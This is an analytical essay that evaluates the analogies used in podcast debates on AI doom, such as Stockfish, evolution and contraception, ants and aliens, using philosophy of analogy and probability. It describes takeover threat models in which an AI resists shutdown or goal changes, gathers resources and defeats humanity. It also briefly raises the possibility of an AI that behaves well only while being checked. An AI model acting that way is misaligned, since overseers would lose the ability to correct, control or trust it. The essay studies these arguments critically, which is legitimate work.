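# Chess, Evolution, Ants and Aliens: Judging the Analogies Used in Podcast Debates on AI Doom

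## The debates and the four comparisons

"AI doom" commonly means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from people. A small circle of researchers and bloggers argued about it for about twenty years before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the subject to a mass audience. Since then, much of the public argument has taken place on podcasts and video channels, in conversations lasting from an hour and a half to more than four hours. The best-known pessimist in these conversations is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control.

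Nobody has yet met an AI that outdoes humanity at everything, so the speakers compare such an AI to things people know. They often use four comparisons. The first is with a chess program that is sure to win by moves nobody can foresee. The second is with evolution, which produced humans who use contraception and love ice cream. The third sets humans beside ants or chimpanzees. In the fourth, the speakers ask listeners to imagine that aliens are about to arrive. Together, the comparisons support three of the four claims in the argument for doom.

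### The argument in four steps

Speakers word the argument differently, but most versions come down to four claims:

1. Machines surpass humans. Researchers build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and research.
2. The machines' goals differ from human goals.
3. The two sets of goals conflict, so that the AI gets more of what it is after if humans are out of the way.
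4. Humans lose the conflict.

None of the four comparisons is about the claim that machines will surpass humans. MIRI's introduction *The Problem*, posted on the institute's website in February 2025, defends that claim from the history of computing. It says that programs for the board game Go went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero passed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. *The Problem* adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that an AI good at AI research could speed up its own improvement.

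The claim about goals depends on how engineers make these systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), an outline of the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, describes the process. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, turns an input into an output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training then repeats one small operation billions of times. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer in the training data, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and nudges the weight that way.

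This method is gradient descent. It changes each weight *w* to *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error grows as *w* grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Engineers choose the data, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but not the individual weights, and they generally cannot tell from the weights what the finished system will do in a new situation.

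An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. MIRI distinguishes two ways this can happen. The makers may choose the wrong goal, as people do in stories about badly worded wishes, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or they may choose a good goal but train a system that ends up with a different one, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI's researchers think the inner problem is more fundamental, because choosing the right goal doesn't help if the makers can't get an AI to adopt it. In Bankless' podcast interview *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a task that doesn't involve morality: copying a strawberry, identical down to the level of its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. He thought nobody knew how to build an AI that was powerful enough to do this and would reliably do only this.

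The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning an aim an agent has for its own sake. On this view, a brilliant mind could care about justice or about the number of paperclips in the world, so intelligence does not guarantee good aims. The thesis concerns only what is possible and leaves open which goals a real training run will produce. To argue about that, the speakers use the analogies with evolution and aliens.

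MIRI's researchers argue that a capable AI whose goals differ from those of humans would come into conflict with them, because nearly any goal gives it reason to gather resources and prevent interference. Suppose an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, as a wall would be. So is a person who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal, because either act would keep the ball from reaching the top. Humans also need air, water, sunlight and food, which are matter or energy that an AI could use for other purposes. They might even build a second superintelligence with different goals, which gives the first a reason to stop them.

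MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would give them roughly two hundred years of thinking time, although MIRI grants that experiments and manufacturing would hold the pace of invention below that. It compares a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a battle between an 11th-century army and a 21st-century one.

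### Who argued, and when

The comparisons spread through a fairly small number of occasions:

- 20 February 2023: Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, interviewed Yudkowsky. They had planned to end on AI and crypto, and gave up that part of their agenda once they had heard the prognosis.
- April 2023: Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer, spent four hours offering Yudkowsky reasons why AI might not kill everyone, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They recorded it a day after *Time* magazine published Yudkowsky's call for a halt to further AI training runs.
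- May 2023: Ross Scott, who makes videos under the name Accursed Farms, debated Yudkowsky as a self-described outsider to the field.
- 15 August 2023: George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving car company, debated Yudkowsky, with Patel as moderator, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023).
- Mid-2024 onward: Liron Shapira has hosted Doom Debates, a show that puts out one or two episodes a week.
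- 11 November 2024: Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, talked with Yudkowsky for four hours and eighteen minutes in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)
- 16 September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which collected the analogies in print.

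Shapira debated Hotz a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did, and later started Doom Debates, which has the most fixed format of these. As Shapira (2026) explains in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, the show consists largely of asking well-informed guests why their P(doom), their personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, is not above 50%. Shapira's own figure is about 50% over roughly twenty years, though he treats it as imprecise and says anything from 10% to 90% would do. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon and forcefully.

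Two people can compare such numbers and still not know why they disagree. To find out, they need to identify a crux, a disputed point that would change a debater's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Scott named one after his debate with Yudkowsky, writing in Accursed Farms' *Discussion / debate with AI expert Eliezer Yudkowsky* that their "entire disagreement rests on" whether AI, as engineers refine it, will make the jump to actual intelligence. Yudkowsky expected that it would, while Scott saw only software that gets better at mimicking the signs of intelligence. The rest of Yudkowsky's argument depends on that point, so it could not persuade Scott unless he changed his mind about it.

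A crux can be any part of the argument. According to the listing for a 2026 episode of Shapira's *Doom Debates!*, the cruxes between the host and a guest who would be content to see AI replace humanity are the orthogonality thesis and what a superintelligence could do.

### The comparisons as their users put them

The evolution comparison supports the claim that an AI's goals will differ from human ones. It treats natural selection as a kind of training with a single target, inclusive genetic fitness: how well an organism passes on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. Yet the humans it produced had no concept of genes until scientists discovered them. They had drives that tended to spread genes in their ancestors' world but can fail to do so in the modern one. "We have sex, but we wear condoms," Yudkowsky said on Bankless.

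The same argument applies to food. A liking for sugar, salt and fat once led people to nourishment, but now it leads them to ice cream, which packs these together as nothing in the ancestral environment did. Yudkowsky and Soares devote a chapter of their book to the argument, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", which also uses the ice cream example, according to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also use sucralose, a sweetener that, as AI Frontiers notes, satisfies the taste for sugar but supplies no energy. They argue that an AI that learned to earn human approval in training might similarly, once it had more power over its surroundings, satisfy whatever drives it had acquired in ways as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

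Speakers also use aliens to support the same claim. They ask listeners to imagine that a species more capable than humanity is on its way to Earth. Listeners would have no grounds to assume that the visitors shared human tastes or kindness, since the visitors would have a different history, and the speakers draw the same conclusion about AI. On Bankless, Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. He said that some minds elsewhere in the sphere are kinder than any human, but that nobody knows how to pick one of those. Patel later suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a system trained on human writing would start from something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered, "You are not training a human there," and said that no human has ever faced the task of learning to predict every person on the internet.

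Speakers use the ant comparison to support the claim of conflict. People who pour the foundations of a house kill the ants underneath, even though they have nothing against them. MIRI uses crabgrass on a construction site instead, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses orangutans, whose forests people clear even though most people wish orangutans well. While promoting the book on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

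The ant comparison also has a hopeful reading. Adams asked on Bankless whether an AI might treat people as people treat ants, which they mostly ignore until the ants get into the cereal. Soares took up that possibility in *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in reply to the essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*. It addresses why an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it instead of leaving it alone.

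The chess analogy supports the claim that humans would lose to an AI, and it usually comes up when somebody asks how the AI would win. Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that he could not predict the next move of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, because he would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to do so, but that "I can predict it's going to win the game." An online supplement to the book, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, extends this to AI that acts in the real world, arguing that as a system gets smarter, it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal, even though its individual moves become harder to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, has called the world "a larger chess board" on which machines will one day make the better moves.

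MIRI's researchers also use Stockfish to explain what they mean by a goal. The program plays to win whatever its opponent does, but changes its plans as soon as something blocks them. They expect a superintelligence to pursue its goals just as persistently and change its methods just as readily, whether or not it has anything like human desires. This use of chess is part of the claim about goals, so a listener who hears Stockfish mentioned has to notice which of the two points the speaker is making.

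The chimpanzee comparison also supports the claim that humans would lose. Speakers often mention chimpanzees alongside ants, but this comparison is about ability rather than the indifference that ants illustrate. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans have the advantage because their intelligence applies to a wider range of problems. On Bankless, Yudkowsky gave the example of walking on the moon. People could do it because they had grasped regularities, such as the hardness of steel, that hold there as well as on Earth, and no chimpanzee could have planned the trip. He said the AI to fear would be one that had more general intelligence than humans, worked out such regularities faster, and had purposes that people would not recognise as good.

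## How to test an argument from analogy

A comparison can make a claim about AI easier to picture without giving anyone a reason to believe it. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to work out when a comparison does supply a reason. An analogy, in their usage, points out ways in which two things are alike. It becomes an argument when someone concludes from those likenesses that the two things share something further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form in three steps:

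1. The source resembles the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

An argument from analogy reasons from a familiar case, the source, to an unfamiliar one, the target. When Yudkowsky argues from contraception, the source is natural selection, which produced humans, and the target is gradient descent, which produces AI systems. The feature he carries over from source to target is that the product ends up with goals other than the one the process selected for. A listener can accept that the two processes are alike in some respects, and that humans ended up with such goals, but still reject the conclusion about AI, because likeness in some respects does not guarantee likeness in others.

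Arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes in a review of the book *By Parallel Reasoning*. People therefore tend to use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough to make stronger arguments, such as superintelligence.

### What philosophers require

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, wrote analogies out as tables in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest one, which asks if people could be living on the Moon:

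| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| is round | is round |
| has air | has no air |
| has people | ? |

Reading across the table shows how the two things are alike and how they differ. Reading down a column matters more, because it shows how the features of one thing depend on each other, usually as cause and effect. The Moon's round shape is no reason to expect people there, since Earth's shape has little to do with why people live on it. But the Moon's lack of air defeats the argument, because people on Earth depend on air.

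Hesse set three requirements for an argument from analogy: the source and target must share some observable properties, causes must connect the features within the source, and no one can have shown that the target lacks something essential to that causal connection. Later philosophers found these requirements too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so in 1749 he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, but his prediction was still reasonable.

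Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposes two looser conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature in the source, whether by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would prevent it.

Neither condition involves counting likenesses, the obvious way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843 that if two things share nine of ten known properties, they will share any further property with a probability of 0.9. But nobody can say how many properties a thing has, and the person making the argument chooses which ones to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presentation of an analogy "always partisan", since advocates stress the likenesses and critics the differences.

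A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But cold makes life harder, so microbes were more likely to live on Mars then than they are now.

### Five questions for a listener

A listener to a debate cannot stop the recording and draw up a table, but five questions cover most of what the philosophers ask for:

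1. Is the analogy meant to explain something, to show that it is possible, or to show that it is likely?
2. Which shared feature carries the conclusion?
3. Which difference would break the argument?
4. Does a rival comparison fit as well and point the other way?
5. What direct evidence could replace the analogy?

The first step is to identify what the analogy is for, because its purpose determines how much it has to show. An analogy used to explain an idea only has to help someone understand it. A single real case can be enough to show that something is possible. Showing that it is likely takes much more, since the speaker needs some idea of how often it happens. In a letter of 1860, Charles Darwin wrote that the comparison with domestic breeding, together with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which he thought was enough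 to justify testing the idea against the facts. A debater who has used an analogy to show that an AI could turn on its makers may then talk as if it had shown that the AI would.

To find the shared feature that matters, a listener can ask why the source case turned out as it did. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The fact that computers are not made of flesh is therefore an objection to a comparison with animals only if the critic can show that the outcome depended on the flesh.

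Courts have long experience of finding differences that make an analogy fail. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The customer had had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They did not apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Lifts and cranes are much more like each other than either is like ginger beer, but the original decision depended on the customer having no chance to inspect the product.

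Considering a rival comparison helps guard against analogies chosen to favor one side. If two sources share the feature the argument relies on but turned out differently, that feature alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Something else must explain the difference, and the listener can look for it in the target.

Direct evidence can make an analogy unnecessary. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did, so the case no longer depended on the resemblance to morphine. Researchers have no superintelligence to test, but they can test parts of an argument about it on existing AI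 systems.

### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

Some skeptics think debaters should largely give up these comparisons. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) collected ten from discussions of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared AI to nuclear weapons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared it to an engineered virus, and the journalist Ezra Klein to a creature that comes through a portal when programmers cast a spell. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can be useful, but he objects that audiences mistake them for arguments and come away with a detailed picture of how future AI will behave, without a credible model to support it.

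Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy. It can explain an unfamiliar concept, put a picture in someone's head, or serve as one example from a reference class, meaning the full set of comparable past cases. He thinks the first two are generally bad as arguments, even if they work well for other purposes. An example from a reference class can support a forecast, but only weakly until the speaker has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that don't support their argument, and worked out how often the outcome occurred. If three of forty comparable cases had ended badly, the base rate would be 7.5%, but an audience that heard only about those three couldn't know that.

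Barnett believes that speakers usually choose their comparisons for the image they evoke. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, and Barnett asked why a golden retriever would not have done just as well. He made the same complaint about evolution, because what a brain learns within one lifetime also produces minds with goals. He cited the AI researcher Quintin Pope's argument that evolution is a poor match for AI training. People who worry about AI are quick to reject comparisons with a toaster or Google Maps. Barnett agrees that these are bad, but he thinks those people examine their own comparisons less strictly. He wanted "detailed object-level arguments" about AI systems themselves instead.

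Barnett's alternative to analogy was to describe his own expectations, in which AIs fit into human society, as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". In a comment below the essay, David Manheim replied that by calling this "straightforward", Barnett was already assuming that the future will continue the past in a simple line rather than, say, exponentially or in jumps. Manheim called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and said that an explicit analogy at least lets people see what the argument is. He also pointed out that Barnett had offered no concrete predictions.

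Manheim is right that extrapolation also argues from a known case to an unknown one. But a forecaster who expects a trend to continue can name a figure and a date that others can check, which few speakers who compare AI to a summoned creature could do. Barnett's essay didn't use this advantage.

Chris Leong, another commenter, thought that most people need something concrete to hold on to and would not be persuaded without analogies. He suggested using analogies in pairs, with the speaker offering one comparison, then a plausible alternative, and explaining why the first was better or where AI fell between the two. Leong thought that Cotra's interview had come close to this, because the host compared AI to a tool like Google Maps immediately after the chimpanzee analogy. Barnett answered that few intelligent optimists about AI think of it that way, and Leong replied that lots of other people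 do. Their exchange suggests that a pair exposes bias only if the other side would have chosen the second comparison itself.

Barnett's essay is less convincing where it judges comparisons apart from the points they were meant to support. It quotes each of the ten in a sentence or two, mostly without the surrounding conversation. Whether a difference matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Rectangles differ from boxes in many ways, but a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter can sensibly guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Similarly, someone who says that AI resembles a virus because it would be hard to contain once it got out is making one narrow point, and the fact that AI does not infect cells does not refute it.

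One item on the list, the comparison of AI risk to *The Terminator*, may not be an analogy. The blogger skluug, who had made the comparison, told Barnett that the film portrays the worry literally, since it is about an AI that goes rogue.

### Metaphors on both sides

Most of Barnett's examples came from people who worry about AI, but the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) found the same fault among people who dismiss it. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, he distrusts articles claiming that AI is nothing new because it is just like some familiar thing, and equally those claiming it is certain to have some effect because it is just like something else.

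The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Barak grants that training rewards a model for predicting text, but denies that this limits what the model can do. As evidence, he compares two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, was 1.97 for the version with 13 billion weights and 1.73 for the one with 175 billion. Since the typical probability of the right token is about *e* raised to minus the error, the smaller version gave it roughly 14% and the larger 17.7%. The larger version was only slightly better at predicting text, but it scored 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, against 9.2% for the smaller one. Language models do resemble parrots in how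 they are trained, but the resemblance doesn't show that their abilities are limited.

Among the analogies used by people worried about AI doom, Barak has some praise for the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. He thinks it explains its scenario well, but he judges separately how likely the scenario is, and he finds it unlikely. He is more critical of the idea of AI as a new species. He is sure that some future AI will resemble an individual creature, but he doubts that most powerful AIs will.

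Barak has argued that human learning is a better metaphor than statistical learning for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but he warns that not every intuition carries over. The metaphor suggests that these networks should benefit a great deal from a curriculum that starts with easy material, as pupils do, but by 2023 he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this. He concluded that the most anyone can probably say is that "This aspect of AI is like X", or that certain AI systems are like X when people use them in a certain way.

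### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Cotra made the comparison that Barnett attacked. The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked which mental pictures of AI were worth highlighting, and Cotra described primatologists who raised baby chimpanzees in their homes for years. In the story, the chimpanzee went for walks and visited grocery stores, and the neighbours loved it. Then something frightened it, and it killed the person who had been like a parent to it. The chimpanzees here stand for hidden motives, whereas on Bankless they stood for a gap in ability.

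If Cotra meant to show that a mind can seem friendly for years and still have dangerous impulses, the chimpanzee example succeeds, and Barnett agrees. Leong thought it useful against people who assume that an AI will turn out moral if its makers raise it well, like a child. The example is much weaker as evidence that AI will probably turn on people. To draw that conclusion, listeners would need to know how often such upbringings end in violence and why an AI's chances should be similar.

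The conclusion depends on a gap between an animal's behaviour and its motives. Cotra expects AI systems to share much of the human picture of the world, partly because they learn from human words. She thinks chimpanzees probably share a good deal of it too, including a sense of how objects behave. She worries that both may have impulses that people neither share nor understand. A good explanation for the gap in chimpanzees is that their impulses come largely from genes that natural selection shaped in the wild, and living in a human home doesn't change those genes.

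The argument could fail because an AI, unlike a chimpanzee, has no wild ancestry. Training shapes all of its weights, which gives developers more influence over the result than a foster parent has over a chimpanzee. Cotra said that producing an AI feels like "breeding or raising", but breeding and raising are quite different. Nobody bred the chimpanzees in her story to be good company, whereas AI developers keep adjusting a system towards responses that people rate highly.

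Dogs are the rival comparison because people bred them, unlike chimpanzees. The website Human Progress argues that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, while dog breeders have selected ruthlessly against aggression. A dog that attacks a person is usually killed, or at least leaves no puppies. Like the chimpanzee, a golden retriever is a nonhuman mind living among people, yet it is normally safe. A nonhuman mind is therefore not necessarily dangerous. The two animals differ because dogs were selected for friendliness, and in that respect AI training looks more like the dog's history than the chimpanzee's.

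The retriever is also a selective choice. People have domesticated only a tiny minority of animal species, and each took a long time. Breeders have also deliberately produced dogs that are aggressive towards other animals, so the result depends on what breeders reward. They can reward only the behaviour they see. This works with dogs partly because a dog is unlikely to work out that it is being judged and behave well until the judging is over, but a superintelligence might do that. Both comparisons therefore depend on whether rewarding good behaviour gives an AI good motives or only teaches it to behave well when somebody is checking.

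Searching the whole reference class, as Barnett suggests, would not resolve this, because someone would first have to choose the class. It could be individual wild animals that people have raised, including many chimpanzees and lions, or species that people have bred for companionship, mostly dogs and cats. That choice would largely determine the answer, and neither class contains an animal more intelligent than its keepers.

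Evidence about the crux has to come from AI systems. Researchers can train a system to behave well, then check whether it still does in situations unlike those in training, or when it has been led to believe that nobody is watching. Cotra and Barnett are closer on this point than their quarrel over animals suggests. Cotra called analogies "really leaky" in the same interview, and said the field badly needed empirical tests to distinguish between the different ways things might go. She expected designing these tests to take a lot of creativity, because researchers would have to make sure that nothing was gaming them and that nobody read too much into the results.

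## Chess: predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that he could predict Stockfish's victory but not its next move. He had first published this argument fifteen years earlier, in a 2008 blog post. *Belief in Intelligence* asks what a person who calls Garry Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player expects to see. Yudkowsky could not predict the former world champion's moves. His best guess was whichever move looked strongest to him, and he would guess the same move for "Mr. G", an imaginary grandmaster well below Kasparov's level. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only the result he expects, which is that Kasparov beats Mr. G.

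A companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), dealt with the surprise itself. The summary in *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, from a group that reread the series together, describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yudkowsky later called an onlooker's position "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who had written about how hard it is to portray characters smarter than their author.

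Speakers on the podcasts replaced Kasparov with Stockfish, which suits the argument better because Kasparov sometimes lost. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3.5 points to 2.5, a result listed in the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*.

### Why it is no paradox

It sounds contradictory to be sure of the result and unsure of every step towards it. A line of probability theory removes the difficulty. If *m* stands for a move the engine might make, then

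P(win) = Σ P(*m*) × P(win after *m*)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible moves. Suppose an onlooker thinks Stockfish will play one of three moves, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and that it would go on to win 99, 99.5 and 98 percent of the time after them. The total is 0.495 + 0.2985 + 0.196, or about 99 percent. Because the sum is a weighted average, it cannot fall below 98 percent however the onlooker spreads the guesses. If every move the engine might choose wins, doubt about the move leaves no doubt about the result.

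Uncertainty about the move matters when the moves lead to different results. Suppose a club player chooses among the same three moves with the same probabilities, but the moves win 90, 20 and 10 percent of the time. The player's overall chance of winning is 53 percent, and an onlooker who learned the move would learn a great deal about who was going to win.

In the formula, "after *m*" means after Stockfish has chosen *m*, with Stockfish also choosing its later moves. If a weighted die chose the moves instead, with probabilities matching the onlooker's guesses, the next move would be exactly as uncertain, but the die would soon blunder and lose. The engine's choice of a move is evidence that the move is good. Yudkowsky made this point about AlphaGo, the Go program, in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Human professionals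 had taken some of AlphaGo's moves for mistakes. He argued that when a person prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, the person should change their opinion of the moves, not of AlphaGo.

Information theory can measure both uncertainty about the moves and uncertainty about the winner. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. An onlooker who considers eight moves equally likely will experience three bits of surprise whichever one the engine plays. An onlooker who gives the engine a 99 percent chance of winning should expect, on average, only 0.08 bits of surprise from the result. A commenter below *Expected Creative Surprises* worked out that if a forecaster's probabilities are right, the surprise they experience matches, on average, the surprise they expected. Someone can therefore be very unsure of the moves without being a bad forecaster.

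The 99 percent confidence in the winner has to come from past results, because an onlooker too weak to guess the moves is also too weak to judge the positions they lead to.

### Ratings

Chess players summarise past results with Elo ratings. For a player whose rating is *D* points below the opponent's,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players each expect half a point per game. A player 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9 percent.

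*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post by a chess player who worries about AI, puts the engine's rating at 3700 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. Under the Elo formula, that 818-point gap gives the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 0.9 percent. Over a hundred games, the highest-rated human in history would score slightly less than one point, probably from two draws, since draws are common at the top level. The figure is approximate because top engines mostly play other engines, so the two ratings come from largely separate groups of players.

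How confidently someone can predict the winner depends on the size of the gap in skill. Deep Blue scored 58 percent against Kasparov, which corresponds to a difference of only about 58 rating points. Someone who knew that difference in advance could not have predicted the winner of a six-game match with any confidence.

The argument also doesn't cover when a large gap will open up. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet by 4.5 points to 1.5. The people who bet against him were right that programs would become strong enough to beat him, but they expected it too soon. When Hotz pressed Yudkowsky on timing in their 2023 debate, Yudkowsky said that the order and dates of new abilities were much harder to foresee than the endpoint.

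### What chess supplies for free

Stockfish has a known goal because its programmers built it to win. One side's win in chess is the other's loss, so predicting that the engine will achieve its goal also means predicting that its opponent will lose. The argument for doom, by contrast, holds that nobody will know what a superintelligence's goal is. Perhaps such an AI would achieve its goal, whatever it was, but people can't infer their own fate from that unless someone shows that the goal is incompatible with their survival.

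Chess also assumes a conflict, since one player can win only if the other loses. The comparison therefore shows at most that humans would lose to a superintelligence that opposed them. It gives no reason to think a superintelligence would oppose them, so citing Stockfish doesn't answer the question "Why would it attack us?"

The rules of chess are fixed. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Outside a game, nobody has a list of legal moves. Yudkowsky thinks this makes a superintelligence more dangerous than the comparison suggests, because it could win by means that no one had thought to guard against. But the lack of fixed rules also weakens the forecast that it would win. Thousands of old games are good evidence about the next one only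 because the rules stay the same and both sides normally start with the same pieces. Humanity has never fought a superintelligence, so there are no results from which to calculate a rating.

A speaker who relies on this argument should also be wary of describing the moves. In the 2023 debate, Hotz asked how the doom would happen and whether it would involve microscopic diamond robots. Yudkowsky said that the argument did not need them, but that he did expect an AI to use such technology. The two then argued over whether anyone could build them. One viewer complained in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* that they spent a lot of time on the strategies of superhuman agents after agreeing that humans could not predict them. Refuting one such story does little to weaken the chess argument, because a strong player has other moves. For the same reason, a vivid story adds little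 support, beyond suggesting that at least one route exists.

### Processes that nobody can shortcut

Wolfram has long argued that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them step by step. He raised this early in his 2024 conversation with Yudkowsky on Machine Learning Street Talk, and the chapter list has the subject at seven minutes and again after an hour and three-quarters. It is an objection to the chess argument because, if a superintelligence is such a process, people cannot work out in advance what it will do, which would seem to include whether it kills them.

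Yet a game played by Stockfish looks like a process of this kind. Nobody has a formula that gives the engine's moves without doing its calculations, but onlookers still know who will win. A commenter below *Belief in Intelligence* had raised the simpler case of a pinball machine, where nobody can say which bumpers the ball will hit, but it will end up at the bottom. "Is gravity really such a genius?" the commenter asked. The commenter meant to challenge Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence, but the example also gives an answer to Wolfram, because it shows that we can easily predict the outcome of a process even when there is no shortcut to predicting each step.

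Some outcomes are hard to forecast even in outline. People can predict where a pinball will end up because they can see that the table slopes, and they can predict that Stockfish will win because they have the record of its games. A forecast about superintelligence needs a comparable basis, and MIRI offers its claim that almost any goal would bring an AI into conflict with people. Irreducibility is little comfort if that claim is right, but if it is wrong, Yudkowsky loses the basis for his forecast, and the success of chess engines can't replace it.

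One listener, commenting below *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, suspected that Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on irreducibility and was frustrated that Wolfram kept returning to the subject. The post describes a different disagreement. In its interpretation, Wolfram thought the possible goals of AI systems were like the possible shapes of mollusc shells, which vary widely but each end up with some place in their environment. He did not share Yudkowsky's sense that a clever system with an arbitrary goal would be lethal. The chess analogy cannot settle this disagreement, which is about whether there would be a contest in the first place.

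### The lottery ticket

A blunter version of the same complaint came up on *Doom Debates* in 2026, when Yudkowsky debated an anonymous opponent who claimed to direct an AI lab. The opponent argued that Yudkowsky should not make confident predictions about the future because it is unpredictable. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a lottery, where anyone holding a single ticket can be confident that it will lose because nobody knows which numbers will come up.

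The reply refutes the complaint as stated. When many outcomes are possible and we don't know which will happen, we can often be nearly certain that a particular one won't. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, a ticket has about a one in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot. Someone who knows nothing about the draw can therefore be more confident that a given ticket won't win the jackpot than experts are in almost any forecast they make about politics or the economy.

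But people can be this sure about a lottery because they can count the possible draws and know that the organisers built the machine to make each one equally likely. Yudkowsky's comparison treats human survival as the winning ticket, one of very few good outcomes among a vast number of bad ones. An optimist who knows just as little could list the goals an AI might have and claim that most of them leave people alone. Developers also don't choose goals at random. They train systems towards behaviour they want, though they may not fully succeed. To get from the lottery to a forecast about AI, Yudkowsky needs to estimate how much of the range of likely goals is safe for humans, which he tries to do through his analogies with evolution and aliens.

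We can be confident that Stockfish will win because of its past results, and that a lottery ticket will lose because we can count the possible draws. Listeners should ask which kind of reasoning a speaker is using, because a superintelligence has no past results and nobody has managed to count the possible outcomes.

### Is there a single scale of ability?

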